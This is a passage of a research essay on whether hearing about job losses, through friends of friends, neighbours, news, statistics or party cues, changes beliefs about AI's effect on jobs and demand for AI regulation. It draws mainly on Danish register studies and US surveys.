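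People who correctly blame technology for job losses may still prefer other policies to restricting it. Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, gave respondents direct cues that technology was displacing workers. Republicans became more likely to demand tighter immigration limits and Democrats more likely to support higher tariffs, but respondents remained reluctant to restrict technology. This suggests that correcting misplaced blame may not be enough to create demand for AI regulation.

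### Whether people now blame AI too readily

Several of Wu's reasons for expecting people to overlook technology as a cause of job loss have weakened since 2016. Employers now volunteer AI as a reason for layoffs, and most Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Unlike welding robots, AI also has identifiable beneficiaries, because it is associated with named companies, products and wealthy executives. People could now easily make the opposite mistake and blame AI for layoffs that had nothing to do with it.

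As long as AI rarely causes layoffs, many of the layoffs people blame on it are probably misattributed. Suppose AI caused ten of 1,000 layoffs, and acquaintances blame it for eight of those ten and, mistakenly, for 3% of the other 990, or about 30. They then blame AI for 38 layoffs, and are wrong about roughly four in five of them. If AI later causes 100 of every 1,000 layoffs and the error rates stay the same, acquaintances blame it for 80 of those and 27 of the rest. They are then wrong about a quarter of the 107 layoffs they blame on AI. Real cases have risen tenfold, but believed cases have risen less than threefold. The error rates here are invented, but any small rate of false blame has this effect. It could explain why young people reported nearly as many AI cases to YouGov in 2023 as to Axios three years later.

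Surveys of people's own job losses suggest something similar. The 3% who told Dixon they had lost a job to AI since 2023 would be nearly five million of about 160 million workers. Employers made about 1.9 million layoffs and discharges a month between January 2023 and July 2026, or about 80 million in total. If 1% of those were due to AI, as Gallup's survey suggests, that would be about 800,000 people, or 0.5% of workers. This is close to the 0.7% that would fit the number of people who report a relative displaced by AI.

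Unlike Gallup's question, Dixon's mentioned AI, which prompts people to think of it. Dixon's would also pick up freelancers who lost clients and people for whom AI was only part of the reason. But the 3% could be correct, in which case AI was behind about 6% of layoffs and five out of six of those workers didn't name it when Gallup asked. Neither survey checked with employers, so they can't show which answer is closer to the truth.

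Researchers could largely settle whether people are right to blame AI for layoffs by comparing accounts of the same layoffs. They would ask workers what the company said and why they think they lost the job, ask the company which tasks its software now does, and ask a few of each worker's friends what happened. If friends blame AI much more often than the workers do, and the companies have no AI doing the work, the friends are mistaken. If the companies do have AI doing the work, the friends guessed right and the workers didn't know.

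A cheaper test would describe a layoff to survey respondents without giving a cause, vary the job at random, and ask what they think caused it. Many should suspect AI when a company dismisses 50 translators. If nearly as many suspect it when a builder dismisses 50 roofers, respondents are blaming AI out of habit. Repeating the survey every year would show whether suspicion changes with what AI can do or with how much news there is about it. Researchers could also check whether people who say they know someone who lost a job to AI mostly name workers in occupations exposed to AI. If many name roofers or nurses' aides, that would cast doubt on their reports.

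A mistaken belief that AI took someone's job should affect demand for regulation just as a correct one does, since the person holding it can't tell the difference. A recession unrelated to AI would therefore also affect that demand. If total layoffs in the example rose from 1,000 to 1,500 while AI still caused ten, acquaintances would blame AI for 53 of them instead of 38, an increase of about 40%.

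## How a nearby job loss changes beliefs about the economy

Knowing someone who was laid off can lead a person to demand AI regulation only if it changes what that person believes. The best evidence of such a change comes from Denmark after the 2008 financial crisis and concerns ordinary unemployment. Danes with more newly unemployed people among their friends of friends thought national unemployment was higher, largely regardless of what work those people did. But they wanted more generous unemployment benefits mainly when many of their friends of friends did work like their own.

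It is hard to tell whether a friend's job loss changes someone's beliefs about the economy, because friends have so much in common. A welder in a port town whose friends are losing their jobs will probably expect hard times. He may have learned that from his friends, or from the empty docks, the local paper or the number of orders at his own yard. Asking him how many friends have lost jobs doesn't solve this, because a pessimist may remember more of them. Alt, Jensen and colleagues (2022) dealt with these problems in *Diffusing Political Concerns* by using government records instead of people's memories.

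### Who knows whom in Denmark

Danish registers hold family relations, education and tax returns for every resident. Alt and colleagues used them to work out who probably knew whom among the 7.98 million people who had lived in the country since 1980. First-degree ties were parents, siblings, partners, coworkers from the past two years, and classmates from a person's last course of study. In firms with 25 or more employees, they counted only coworkers with a similar education. The median survey respondent had 81 first-degree ties. The mean was 224, about three-quarters of them coworkers.

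The registers omit cousins, brothers-in-law, and friends from outside work and school, and they include many people who hardly ever speak to each other. To see how much this matters, Alt and colleagues surveyed 1,506 Danish adults in 2018. In the previous year, the average respondent had talked to more than half of their family and coworker ties and had discussed economics or politics with at least 30% of them. Respondents had kept up with fewer classmates. Only 9% said they never start a discussion after someone they know becomes unemployed.

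Alt and colleagues measured beliefs with a telephone survey of several thousand working Danes each January and February from 2010 to 2013. Interviewers asked respondents to estimate the national unemployment rate and the chance of being without a job at some point that year, and asked for their views on benefits and parties. Because the survey and the registers share identity numbers, the researchers could look up how many of each respondent's ties had recently become unemployed. They counted someone as newly unemployed if the registers showed them out of work in the November before the survey but not a year earlier. About 3% of working-age Danes were newly unemployed each year.

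### Why friends of friends

The main analysis excludes the respondents' own friends and looks at second-degree ties, such as a sister's coworker whom the respondent has never met. A stranger's job loss can affect the respondent only if somebody passes on the news, whereas a friend's job loss could also change someone's politics through pity, or because the friend has new opinions and argues for them. Using second-degree ties also makes the direction of influence clear. When two friends hold similar views, either could have persuaded the other, but a respondent's pessimism does not cause a sister's coworker to lose a job.

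The respondent and a second-degree tie could still both be reacting to the same bad local economy. To reduce this risk, Alt and colleagues removed every second-degree tie who lived in the respondent's municipality. They also removed anyone who lived in the same parish (Denmark's smallest administrative unit) as the person linking them to the respondent. These two rules reduced the median number of second-degree ties from 7,831 to 4,364.

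They then used fixed effects to adjust for what respondents in similar circumstances had in common. A fixed effect gives each group its own baseline, so that respondents are compared only with others in their group. The groups here were people in the same industry, broad occupation, level of education or parish in a given year. If all bank employees were pessimistic in 2011, the fixed effects remove that shared pessimism, and the remaining comparison is whether a bank employee with more unemployed friends of friends was more pessimistic than other bank employees.

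The adjustment seems to work. Before it, respondents whose share of newly unemployed friends of friends was one percentage point higher were 0.4 points more likely to have just become unemployed themselves, which suggests shared risks. After it, the difference was 0.03 points and indistinguishable from zero.

Alt and colleagues also ran a placebo test in which they replaced every first-degree tie with a randomly chosen stranger who lived in the same municipality and worked in the same broad industry, then counted job losses among the people the stranger knew. If hidden local or industrial conditions were producing the results, these fake networks should have produced them too. They had no detectable effect on beliefs about unemployment or on support for more generous benefits.

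In the placebo test for voting, respondents whose fake networks had lost more jobs were less likely to vote for the left. This effect was about two-thirds the size of the real networks' effect, which ran in the opposite direction. It therefore can't explain the main result, but a placebo should have no effect. Something other than word of mouth still affects the voting estimates, so the results on beliefs are more trustworthy.

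### How much beliefs moved

For each one-percentage-point rise in the share of their second-degree ties who were newly unemployed, Danes' guess at the national unemployment rate rose by about a quarter of a point, and their estimate of their own chance of becoming unemployed rose by 0.74 points. The table shows the effect of a three-point rise, roughly the difference between the quarter of respondents with the least affected networks (1% newly unemployed) and the quarter with the most affected (4%). It also shows the effect of the respondent's own recent job loss for comparison.

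| Outcome | Three-point rise among friends of friends | Own job loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guess at national unemployment rate | +0.7 points | +1.4 points |
| Own chance of unemployment this year | +2.2 points | +31 points |
| Wants more generous unemployment insurance | +2.0 points | +15 points |
| Intends to vote for a left-wing party | +2.3 points | +3.5 points |
| Voted for a left-wing party in 2011 | +3.7 points | +8.1 points |

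The result in the first row is the most robust. It barely changes when Alt and colleagues adjust for ten personal characteristics, including income, age and home ownership, or for what the same person said a year earlier. The effect on perceived personal risk halves when they adjust for the ten characteristics. The effect on support for insurance is significant only at the 10% level before those adjustments, and with them it shrinks by a quarter and is no longer statistically significant. The voting result changes little when they adjust for personal characteristics, but it vanishes when they adjust for how the respondent intended to vote in the previous survey. Alt and colleagues attribute this to noise, since the share of a person's friends of friends who become unemployed changes little from year to year. That is plausible, but it means the evidence comes mostly from comparing different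 people rather than from observing people change their minds.

Danes guessed on average that unemployment was 8.5%, when the actual rate was around 6%. Hearing of another job loss raised the typical respondent's guess, making it less accurate.

Hearing about job losses might have made people better informed about their own risk. Those in hard-hit networks were at higher risk in estimates that don't adjust for industry, education and parish, and people don't make that adjustment in their heads. A clerk who hears that several clerks elsewhere have lost their jobs has learned something true about the risk to clerks, even if she can't tell how much of it is due to those factors.

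### Direct ties and distant ones

Alt and colleagues repeated the analysis for first-degree ties. A job loss by a direct tie had four to eight times as much effect as one by a friend of a friend on perceived personal risk, support for insurance and left-wing voting, but about the same effect on beliefs about the national unemployment rate. Alt and colleagues suggest that direct ties resemble the respondent more, so their job losses are more informative about the respondent's own risk, while any job loss is equally informative about the country. If people simply heard less about friends of friends, distant job losses should have had less effect on beliefs about national unemployment too.

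However, the national estimate for first-degree ties is too imprecise to support strong conclusions. It is consistent with no effect and with one about four times as large as the effect for a friend of a friend.

Any single job loss has a very small effect. One newly unemployed first-degree tie raises the respondent's estimate of their own risk by about 0.11 points, and one newly unemployed friend of a friend raises it by about 0.017. But in this comparison the average respondent has 186 first-degree ties, about five of them newly unemployed, and 4,487 friends of friends, about 103 of them newly unemployed. In total, first-degree ties add about 0.6 points and friends of friends add about 1.7. If the estimates are right, friends of friends account for about three-quarters of the effect.

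Polls on AI ask whether respondents know anyone who lost a job to it, and most people would not count their sister's coworker. Respondents who truthfully answer no may still have heard several such stories, so comparing them with those who answer yes would understate the effect of word of mouth.

Few people could name even ten unemployed friends of friends, but the estimate requires only that a few of the 103 stories reach the respondent and make an impression. It is still reasonable to doubt an effect this large from people this remote, because it could also reflect shared economic conditions that the adjustments missed. When Alt and colleagues leave out everyone in the respondent's own region (Denmark has five), the effect on the national guess falls by more than half and the effect on voting intentions nearly disappears. Distance could weaken either gossip or shared conditions, so this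 check doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Whose job loss changes policy views

Alt and colleagues tested whether people take a layoff as a warning about their own job or as evidence about the country. They measured the share of each respondent's friends of friends who worked in the same industry or broad occupation as the respondent, which averaged 43%. They then checked whether job losses had more effect on respondents with a larger share.

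The next table applies their estimates to a three-point rise in newly unemployed friends of friends, at the two extremes. Hardly anyone is at either extreme, so the comparison between the columns matters more than the individual numbers.

| Outcome | No friends of friends in similar work | All of them in similar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guess at national unemployment rate | +0.6 points | +0.8 points |
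| Own chance of unemployment this year | +0.8 points | +5.9 points |
| Wants more generous unemployment insurance | −0.4 points | +8.1 points |
| Intends to vote for a left-wing party | +1.9 points | +3.4 points |

People revised their view of the national economy by about the same amount whatever work their friends of friends did. Their sense of their own risk changed much more when those people did work similar to their own, and their support for insurance changed only then.

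Alt and colleagues conclude that the motive is egotropic, meaning that Danes wanted better benefits because they were worried about their own prospects. News about people in other lines of work made the country look worse to Danes but did not increase their support for better benefits, which it should have done if their concern had been for the country. Support rose only among people who had reason to think they might soon need the benefits themselves.

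The voting data provide a second argument against a sociotropic explanation. Sociotropic voters, as Kinder and Kiewiet described them, turn against whoever is in power in bad times. Denmark had a centre-right government until the 2011 election and a centre-left one afterwards, and the surveys cover both. Job losses among friends of friends raised support for the left over the whole period and had no clear effect on support for the governing parties.

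Researchers on American elections disagree along similar lines. *Local Unemployment and Voting for President* (Park and Reeves, 2020) describes one camp that thinks local unemployment helps Democrats, because voters trust them more on the issue, and another that thinks voters use it to judge the party in office. The Danish result favours the first. The voting test therefore rules out sociotropic voters (those who worry only about the country) who punish the government, but not sociotropic voters who choose the party they think will fix unemployment.

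The test of similar work has weaknesses too. It compares people whose friends of friends are mostly in their own line of work with people whose friends of friends are more mixed, rather than comparing an accountant's job loss with a nurse's. The two groups may differ in other ways. For example, people surrounded by others in the same trade may have skills that are useful nowhere else, and so may react more strongly to any bad news. The difference in effect between the groups is statistically significant at the 5% level for insurance but only at the 10% level for personal risk, and for voting it could easily be chance.

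Sympathy is another possible explanation. A nurse may want better benefits for laid-off nurses because she knows what their work is like, rather than because she expects to be laid off herself. Surveying retired nurses would test this, since they have the same sympathies and no job to lose, but Alt and colleagues surveyed only people in the labour force.

That gap matters for AI, because support for regulation is high among people over 65, most of whom have no job to lose.

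### From one's own job to the country's

Americans also draw conclusions about the national economy from their own experiences. *Personal Experiences and Expectations about Aggregate Outcomes* (Kuchler and Zafar, 2019) uses a monthly Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey of about 1,200 heads of household, each of whom takes part for up to a year. Respondents estimate the percentage chance that national unemployment will be higher in 12 months, and the average answer is about 37%.

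At any given time, unemployed people put the chance that US unemployment will be higher in a year 6.7 points above what employed people do. Most of this difference reflects the kind of people who become unemployed. When Kuchler and Zafar followed the same individuals into and out of work, their estimates changed by only 1.44 points. Comparing unemployed people with employed people therefore exaggerates the effect of losing a job more than fourfold. Polls that compare people who know someone displaced by AI with people who don't may exaggerate the effect of knowing someone for the same reason.

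People who had just lost a job did not become noticeably more pessimistic about the country, but those who found work after being unemployed became about two points more optimistic. If friends react in the same way, whether someone finds new work after an AI layoff may matter as much as the layoff. Seeing someone replaced by software in March get a better job by June would then be reassuring. The Danish measure counts people as newly unemployed on a single date in November, so it includes some who would have found work before the interview. Alt and colleagues still find a net increase in pessimism, so in Denmark the job losses evidently affected beliefs more than the new jobs did.

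A change of 1.44 points is small enough to be reasonable. Kuchler and Zafar calculated how much a perfectly rational person should learn from losing a job. Their example is a person who starts out seeing a 37% chance that unemployment will rise, and who has a 3% risk of losing a job if it doesn't. For this person, a shift of 1.44 points is rational if job loss is about 6% more likely when unemployment is rising, which makes the risk about 3.2% instead of 3%.

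Kuchler and Zafar nevertheless think that people generalise naively, and their best evidence is about house prices. People in areas where prices had risen one percentage point faster expected national prices to rise 0.1 percentage points faster. Respondents relied on local prices just as much in places where those prices don't usually follow the national trend, whereas a careful forecaster would rely on them less there. People without a college degree or with weak numerical skills extrapolated more from their own experience, about both house prices and jobs.

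However, becoming unemployed had no significant effect on most of people's other economic expectations, such as those for inflation or share prices. If the same holds for AI, an acquaintance's layoff would make people more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs but not more worried about its effect on privacy, which is a bigger concern than jobs in current polls.

People also generalise from the circumstances of others like them. In *Mecro-Economic Voting*, Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg (2014) asked Americans to estimate the national unemployment rate. The estimates tracked the economic conditions of people similar to the respondent and correlated with how people voted. This is compatible with the Danish result, in which similarity made no difference to beliefs about the country. People mostly know others like themselves, so they hear about more job losses when people like them are losing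 jobs. Similar people's cases can therefore dominate even if each case counts equally once someone has heard of it.

This makes the two motives harder to separate than the textbook terms suggest. A voter may sincerely judge a government by how the country is doing, but base their view of the country largely on their own trade and town. If software developers are losing work and construction workers aren't, a developer and a builder who both care only about the country could reach opposite conclusions about how it is doing.

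Ansolabehere and colleagues also found that people's views of the national economy, and their support for the president, follow their state's unemployment rate. This could be because they know more people who are out of work or because they read about layoffs in the state's newspapers.

### People next door

Evidence on neighbours helps separate what people see for themselves from what they read. Bisgaard, Dinesen and Sønderskov (2016), in *Reconsidering the Neighborhood Effect*, also used Danish registers, which record where everyone lives. For about 6,000 respondents in surveys from 2002 to 2011, they compared the share of adults out of work within 80 metres of the respondent's home with how satisfied the respondent was with the Danish economy.

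People with more unemployed neighbours were less satisfied. The analysis controlled for the respondent's own unemployment, unemployment in the household, income, education, political leaning and conditions in the municipality. The association was similar for every radius between 80 and 250 metres, then faded, and had disappeared by about 1,500 metres. This pattern would be expected if people react to neighbours they see or talk to.

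The effect is small. Going from a street where nobody is out of work to one where 44% are, among the highest rates in the sample, lowers satisfaction by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. By comparison, the gap between the far left and the far right of the political scale is about 1.7 points.

Unemployment in wider areas seems to affect opinion through local news. Bisgaard and colleagues found that the unemployment rate for the whole municipality affected the views of people who read newspapers a lot, but not of people who read none. Those who read no newspapers responded instead to unemployment close to where they lived. Most earlier studies used counties or other large areas, so they may have attributed to everyday contact an effect that came from the local press.

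For more than half the sample, the unemployment rate within 2,500 metres differed by over five percentage points from the rate within 80 metres. Comparing American counties to find the effect of AI layoffs would also miss such local differences, and wouldn't distinguish people who know a displaced worker from people who have only read about one.

Neighbours' unemployment also affected approval of the government and voting intentions, which the egotropic reading does not easily explain, because neighbours mostly do different jobs and their layoffs should reveal little about the risk to one's own. But Denmark had a right-wing government throughout those surveys. Voters who blamed the government and voters who wanted the left's welfare policies would both have turned away from it, so the result can't distinguish between them. Neighbours also tend to have similar incomes, and people may treat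 a layoff on their street as a warning even when the neighbour's job has nothing in common with theirs.

### What carries over to AI

All four studies concern ordinary unemployment, and in the Danish cases the cause was familiar. Danish unemployment had nearly tripled after the financial crisis, from about 2% to 6%, so people who heard about a layoff already knew there was a recession. Someone who hears about a job lost to AI must first attribute the loss to AI, and many don't. The Danes also had no equivalent of the debate over AI, whose makers promise new jobs and whose critics predict mass unemployment.

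Unemployment insurance is also an unusually direct response to fear of losing a job. In 2010 Denmark's centre-right government had cut the maximum duration of unemployment benefits from four years to two, and the left-wing parties attacked the change in the 2011 campaign. Danes who felt less secure therefore had an obvious remedy and parties that supported it. The effects on support for helping the poor, or for public investment to revive the economy, were smaller than the effect on support for unemployment insurance and statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI regulation may be more like those policies than like insurance, since a rule about how companies use AI doesn't replace a laid-off worker's income.

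Danes may also pass on this sort of news more than most. In a survey of 46 European countries around 2009, Denmark came fourth for discussing politics with friends.

The effect would be small even if it did carry over. If AI newly displaced 1% of workers in a single year, far faster than the payroll data suggest so far, and those who heard about it reacted as the Danes did, support for more generous benefits would rise by about 0.8 points. About 0.65 points would come through friends of friends and 0.16 through direct ties. The displaced workers' own change in views would add about 0.15 points. That increase would be too small for an ordinary poll to detect, and too small to explain why support for AI regulation is already so widespread.

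The same estimates imply that each newly unemployed Dane created about 0.8 new supporters of more generous benefits, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 1.5. If everyone has n ties of a certain kind, one job loss raises the share of unemployed ties by 1/n for n different people, so the total does not depend on n. The figure is close to the one supporter per lost job in the Axios example, but it adds up very small shifts among thousands of people. The full figure may be higher, because the Danish estimates leave out ties in the same municipality, through whom news probably travels best.

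A layoff caused by AI should alarm people in similar jobs more than a recession layoff does, and perhaps alarm everyone else less. A layoff in a recession may mean only that one firm was badly run or had borrowed too much, but if software replaces someone at another company, one's own employer can buy the same software. A roofer, though, has little reason to expect to be replaced because a translator was. If the Danish pattern holds, demand for regulation would start in a few exposed occupations, while most people would only become more pessimistic about the country's economy.

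Denmark's registers could show whether this is happening. Researchers would repeat the analysis of Alt and colleagues with recent data, count separately the friends of friends who lost jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI, and ask respondents about AI rules as well as benefits. The Danish definition of new unemployment should also include some graduates who were never hired, provided they register as unemployed. If job losses in exposed occupations affect views about AI no more than job losses among roofers do, then either people don't hear that AI was involved or they don't connect it with regulation.

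## News, statistics and using AI as other sources of belief

Most young Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs don't report losing one to it or knowing anyone who has. In the Axios poll, 27% of adults under 35 had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had, while 73% of people under 30 told Pew that AI will leave the country with fewer jobs. Even if all of the 27% expected fewer jobs, another 46% of young adults would expect the same without that personal contact. This estimate is rough because the polls cover slightly different ages. Older people are about as pessimistic and report less contact, so the gap should be larger for them.

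The fear must therefore come mostly from somewhere else. People could get it from using AI, economic statistics, the news or their political party, and each source would produce a different pattern. If the fear came from using AI, it should be rare among people who don't use it. If it came from statistics, it should rise and fall with unemployment. News could alarm readers about the country without changing how they see their own job, and a party's influence would show up as disagreement between Democrats and Republicans.

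### Using AI

Workers who use AI are more afraid of losing their job to it, but those who don't use it are afraid too. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 Americans in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. They asked workers to estimate their chance, from 0 to 100%, of losing their job within two years to generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images). The average estimate was 20% overall, 25% among workers who used AI on the job and 18% among those who didn't.

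Until March 2026 the researchers asked only AI users about this risk, so the 18% and 20% figures come from a single wave. They also ended the interview for anyone who had never heard of generative AI, and those people might have been less worried.

Taken literally, the average answer means that about 32 million of 160 million American workers will lose their jobs to AI by March 2028. Few respondents can have meant that, since 53% of non-users and 40% of users put their own risk below 5%. A minority with very high answers pulls up the average. Hartley and colleagues cite estimates that workers expect a 13% to 18% risk of losing a job for any reason each year, or 24% to 33% over two years. For the average answer to fit these estimates, AI would have to account for 60% to 80% of the job loss people expect. More likely, a question that names AI makes people think of AI first.

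Among people who used AI at work, ten more hours of use a week was also associated with 3.2 points more fear, even between people of the same age, sex, race, education and broad occupational group. The less fearful half of users were more likely to use AI for writing (49% against 34%), while the more fearful half were more likely to use it for programming (17% against 13%) or technology design (19% against 13%). Hartley and colleagues think that workers learn from watching the software, so someone who has it tidy up an email sees it as a helper, while a programmer who watches it write a program sees it as a possible replacement.

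This is a correlation, and it has other possible explanations. Workers who are already frightened may use AI more to keep up. Companies that push AI hardest may also be cutting staff, so heavy users may know more people who have lost jobs, and that personal contact would explain part of the pattern. Broad groups such as computer and mathematical occupations also include jobs with very different levels of risk. A study that gave ChatGPT to randomly chosen people, described in the next section, avoids these problems. Heavy users may also misjudge their own risk. In Gallup's layoff survey, technology workers who used AI at least monthly were about a third as likely to lose their jobs as those who used it less.

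Gallup's panel of workers shows the same link between use and fear, and a hint that it depends on the employer. According to Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, people who use AI at least several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear for their jobs as occasional users. The difference was much smaller among workers who felt respected at work or thought their employer cared about their wellbeing, including when Makridis followed the same people over time. If workers judged their risk only by what AI can do, a considerate boss should make little difference. (Considerate employers may, of course, also be less likely to lay people off.)

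People who use AI at work are more worried than everyone else, but this difference accounts for little of the overall level of worry. Without it, the average would be 18% instead of 20%. Some of the people who don't use AI at work will have tried it at home, but they can't have become worried by watching AI do their own job.

### Fear and the record of job losses

Hartley and colleagues then checked whether jobs were disappearing faster where AI could do more of the work. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much occupations changed rather than how they stood. Lawyers and roofers differ in countless ways, but as long as those differences are stable, they cancel out. In simplified form, the equation is

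outcome = a(occupation) + d(month) + β × exposure × after + error

Here a is the occupation's usual level, and d is whatever affected all occupations in that month. Exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks could take half as long with a language model, and "after" is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 from then on. β is how much more the outcome changed in a highly exposed occupation than in an unexposed one. The method works only if all occupations would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. Hartley and colleagues see no sign that job losses diverged earlier, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found exposed and unexposed occupations drifting apart before 2022 in the payroll data.

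Neither job postings nor job losses changed by a statistically significant amount. For every ten points of AI use predicted by an occupation's exposure, postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations. The share of employed people who became unemployed each month, normally about 1.1%, rose by 0.14 points. The data are also compatible with larger changes, such as an 8% fall in postings or a 0.37-point rise in the monthly rate, which would mean a third more people becoming unemployed.

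The data also stop before the survey they are meant to test. The postings run to February 2025 and the job losses to November 2025, but most workers first gave their own estimates in March 2026. When Hartley and colleagues used another exposure score, which Anthropic built largely from how people use AI, postings fell by a statistically significant 11% for every ten points of exposure. They distrust this result because companies already under pressure to cut labour costs may adopt AI fastest. That objection is fair, but a score based on actual use may also be better at finding where AI is doing the work. An average across all ages could also easily miss a shortfall confined to young workers, like the one in the payroll data.

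On this evidence, workers' fears far exceeded actual job losses through 2025. Hartley and colleagues can't tell whether workers were correctly forecasting later losses or misreading their own experience of AI. Because the workers' forecast had a date, it should be possible to tell by March 2028.

### Why people forget statistics

Aggregate data are unlikely to be the source of the fear of AI job losses, since they have mostly been reassuring. Unemployment is about 4%, and total employment has grown since ChatGPT's release. Yet more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than did a year ago. Reassuring statistics may persuade so few people partly because people forget them.

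In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) asked 985 people online about three imaginary products, each with some positive and some negative reviews. Participants guessed how likely a randomly chosen review was to be positive, and accurate guesses improved their chance of a $30 bonus. The researchers told them that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible starting guess was 50%.

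Each participant then received a statistic about one product, such as that four of 13 sampled reviews were positive. For another, they read a story, a single review with a description of what happened to the reviewer. In one, a man called Justin got stale fish and a rude waiter at a sushi restaurant. They received no further information about the remaining product. Participants gave their guesses immediately and again a day later, without being shown the information a second time. The table shows how far the information moved their guesses from 50%, and how many people correctly remembered whether they had seen a story or a statistic and whether it was good or bad.

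| Information | Effect at once | Effect a day later | Correct recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 61% |

In the published version of *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), a statistic had slightly more influence than a story at first, but after a day it had lost 73% of its effect, while the story had lost only 32%. Only 7% of participants could still give the exact statistic.

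Further experiments suggest that this happens because people confuse memories that resemble each other, and one set of numbers looks much like another. The advantage of stories grew when participants had to keep track of six products instead of one. Asking people to imagine a typical review while they read a statistic helped, because it gave them something distinctive to associate with the number. Stories that resembled each other faded faster.

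This could apply to jobs. Most people would remember a cousin who trained the software that replaced her more easily than a monthly unemployment rate that is hard to tell from the previous month's. By the same mechanism, such stories will probably have less effect as they become more common, because the tenth AI layoff someone hears about will resemble the first nine.

The experiment doesn't show that friends are more persuasive than the news, though. Justin was a stranger described in a paragraph, much more like someone in a newspaper profile than a cousin. Participants also had no earlier opinion about the products. They waited only a day, so the experiment doesn't show whether a story still influences survey answers months later.

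In a follow-up experiment by Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), participants judged imaginary companies using information, half of which was false or irrelevant. False numbers had little effect on their opinions, but false stories had a clear effect even after participants learned the stories were false, according to ECONtribute's *Why we prefer stories to statistics*. People who have heard that AI caused a layoff might therefore go on worrying about AI even if the company shows that AI had nothing to do with it.

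### The news

Mutz, the political scientist behind the experiments on trade and automation, argues that people's beliefs about the whole country come mainly from the news. In *The Origins of Perceptions of Mass Collectives*, a chapter of her book *Impersonal Influence* (1998), she begins with an objection to this view. Although people can't see the whole country for themselves, they might not rely on the media to learn about it. They might instead generalise from their own lives, rely on what friends tell them, or believe whatever suits their party.

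News coverage often has little effect on people's views of their own lives, but it does shape their views of what is happening to everyone else. Mutz argues that earlier research on media influence looked contradictory because it mixed these two kinds of judgment. Once researchers separate them, the findings agree surprisingly well.

She adds in *The Politicization of Personal and Collective Experience* that people's views of how others are doing matter more in politics than their own experience. Losing a job changes a person's daily life far more than reading about unemployment does, but reading about it appears to have greater consequences for American politics. In the studies she reviews, losing a job had virtually no effect on how people voted. This counts against the idea that a friend's layoff changes someone's politics, since the worker's own layoff should have a stronger effect. But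 those studies are decades old and American, and Alt and colleagues found that Danish voters moved left when people in their wider networks lost jobs.

There is also good evidence against a strong media effect. Hopkins, Kim and Kim (2017), as summarised in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Political Media & Their Consequences*, compared the tone of 490,039 news articles about the economy over more than three decades with 245,947 people's answers to a long-running consumer survey. Coverage did not systematically turn gloomy before the public did, so journalists seem to have reflected people's views more than they changed them.

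AI may be different because most people can't observe its effect on jobs directly. They can judge the ordinary economy from food prices and their own pay, but few can see how many support teams are shrinking. Journalists may also cover AI job losses out of proportion to their number. Researchers writing for LSE (2015) argue that the media may respond more to changes in the economy than to its level, and more to what people expect than to what has happened. A jump in layoffs that employers blame on AI is more likely to make headlines than months with few such layoffs or a company that keeps its staff.

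The timing of public concern fits this account. Concern about AI jumped in the first months after ChatGPT's release, when very few people could have lost jobs to AI. *Substance or Spectacle* (Ford, 2026) analyses a Pew survey from two weeks after the release, before that jump, in which 71% of workers who gave an opinion already expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) counts articles on AI and the economy in about 2,000 American dailies and finds that coverage surged in the following years. However, news of ChatGPT reached the public at the same time as the product itself, so the timing can't separate the effect of reading about it from the effect of trying it.

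Some of that coverage repeats forecasts by the people who build AI. A journalist at Axios (2026) thinks executives' predictions of job losses are feeding public apprehension. Experiments show that a forecast alone can change political attitudes. Researchers had 1,202 people in Britain read about a future in which AI either destroys more jobs than it creates or creates more than it destroys (ScienceBlog). Those who read the pessimistic version reported less trust in democratic institutions, and the same experiment with 1,200 Americans had the same result. Participants did not have to know a displaced worker. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* concludes that the political effects of AI can begin before any jobs disappear. The summaries don't report how long the loss of trust lasts, and the effect of reading one scenario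 in a survey may fade as quickly as that of a statistic.

### Party

Democrats and Republicans have only recently begun to differ in how likely they think technology or AI is to eliminate their own jobs. Bloom and Makridis used Gallup's panel of workers aged 25 to 65, and counted independents with the party they had last identified with. Across 2024 and 2025, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought it at least somewhat likely that they would lose their job this way within five years, too small a difference to be reliable. In an update, Bloom and Makridis report a gap of 4.2 points in the first quarter of 2026.

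Democrats are almost certainly more worried than Republicans about AI's effect on their work. In the June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to Gadget Review's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*. Axios reports that 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expect AI to harm their career opportunities and wages.

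Differences in occupation don't explain why Democrats are more fearful of AI than Republicans. Democrats do work in somewhat more exposed occupations, and 30% of them use AI at work at least several times a week, compared with 25% of Republicans. But the difference in use disappears once Bloom and Makridis adjust for education, while the difference in fear remains after such adjustments. Occupations also change too slowly to account for a gap that opened within months.

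Political signals are a more plausible explanation for the partisan gap. Axios reports that the Trump administration is at odds with Anthropic, a leading AI company, over safeguards against military and surveillance uses of its models. It finds that 44% of Republicans have become more positive about AI in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. People also tend to think better of the economy when their own party holds the presidency, and Mutz considered this kind of partisan reasoning as an alternative to news coverage as an explanation. If such reasoning explains the gap, the gap should reverse under a Democratic president.

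Party affiliation can't explain most of the fear. If Democrats in the Reuters poll had been only as worried as Republicans, the overall figure would have been about 47% instead of 53%. Brookings also reviewed broad surveys of voters' attitudes to AI and found mixed or unclear differences between the parties.

### Worry for others and worry for oneself

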